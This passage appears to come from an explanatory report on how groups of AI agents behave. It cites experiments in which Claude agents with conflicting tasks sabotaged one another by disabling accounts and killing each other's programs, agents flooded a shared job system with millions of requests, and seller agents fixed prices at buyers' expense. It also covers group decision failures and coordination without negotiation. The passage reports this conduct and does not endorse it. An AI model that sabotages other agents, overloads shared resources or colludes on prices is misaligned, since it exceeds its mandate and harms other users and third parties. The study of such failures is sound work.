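Sometimes no joint plan can satisfy everyone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Some disabled other agents' accounts or wrote scripts that kept shutting down other agents' programs.

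Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. At least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, so the avoidable loss was the fighting and the wasted work. A coordinator that received all three requests could have noticed that they contradicted each other before writing any code.

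In another of the company's experiments, agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests to get their own jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents that cooperate well can still harm people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't message each other, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Coordinating prices this way raises the sellers' total profit at the buyers' expense, as does the producers' best plan in the simulated markets.

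### When separate agents share one goal

Agents can do badly together even when they all want the same result and have no competing users. In experiments, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision with two options, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups can evidently fail to use what their members know even when nobody has a reason to hide it, as the Opus 5 teams did in the clinic.

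Agents need little discussion for other tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), agents on a grid shared out destinations. When several wanted the same one, each separately named the agent that should get it. With five of seven models, the agents agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and with the best model in 99%. Thinking alike helped here, unlike in the server experiment, because the agents had to name the same winner.
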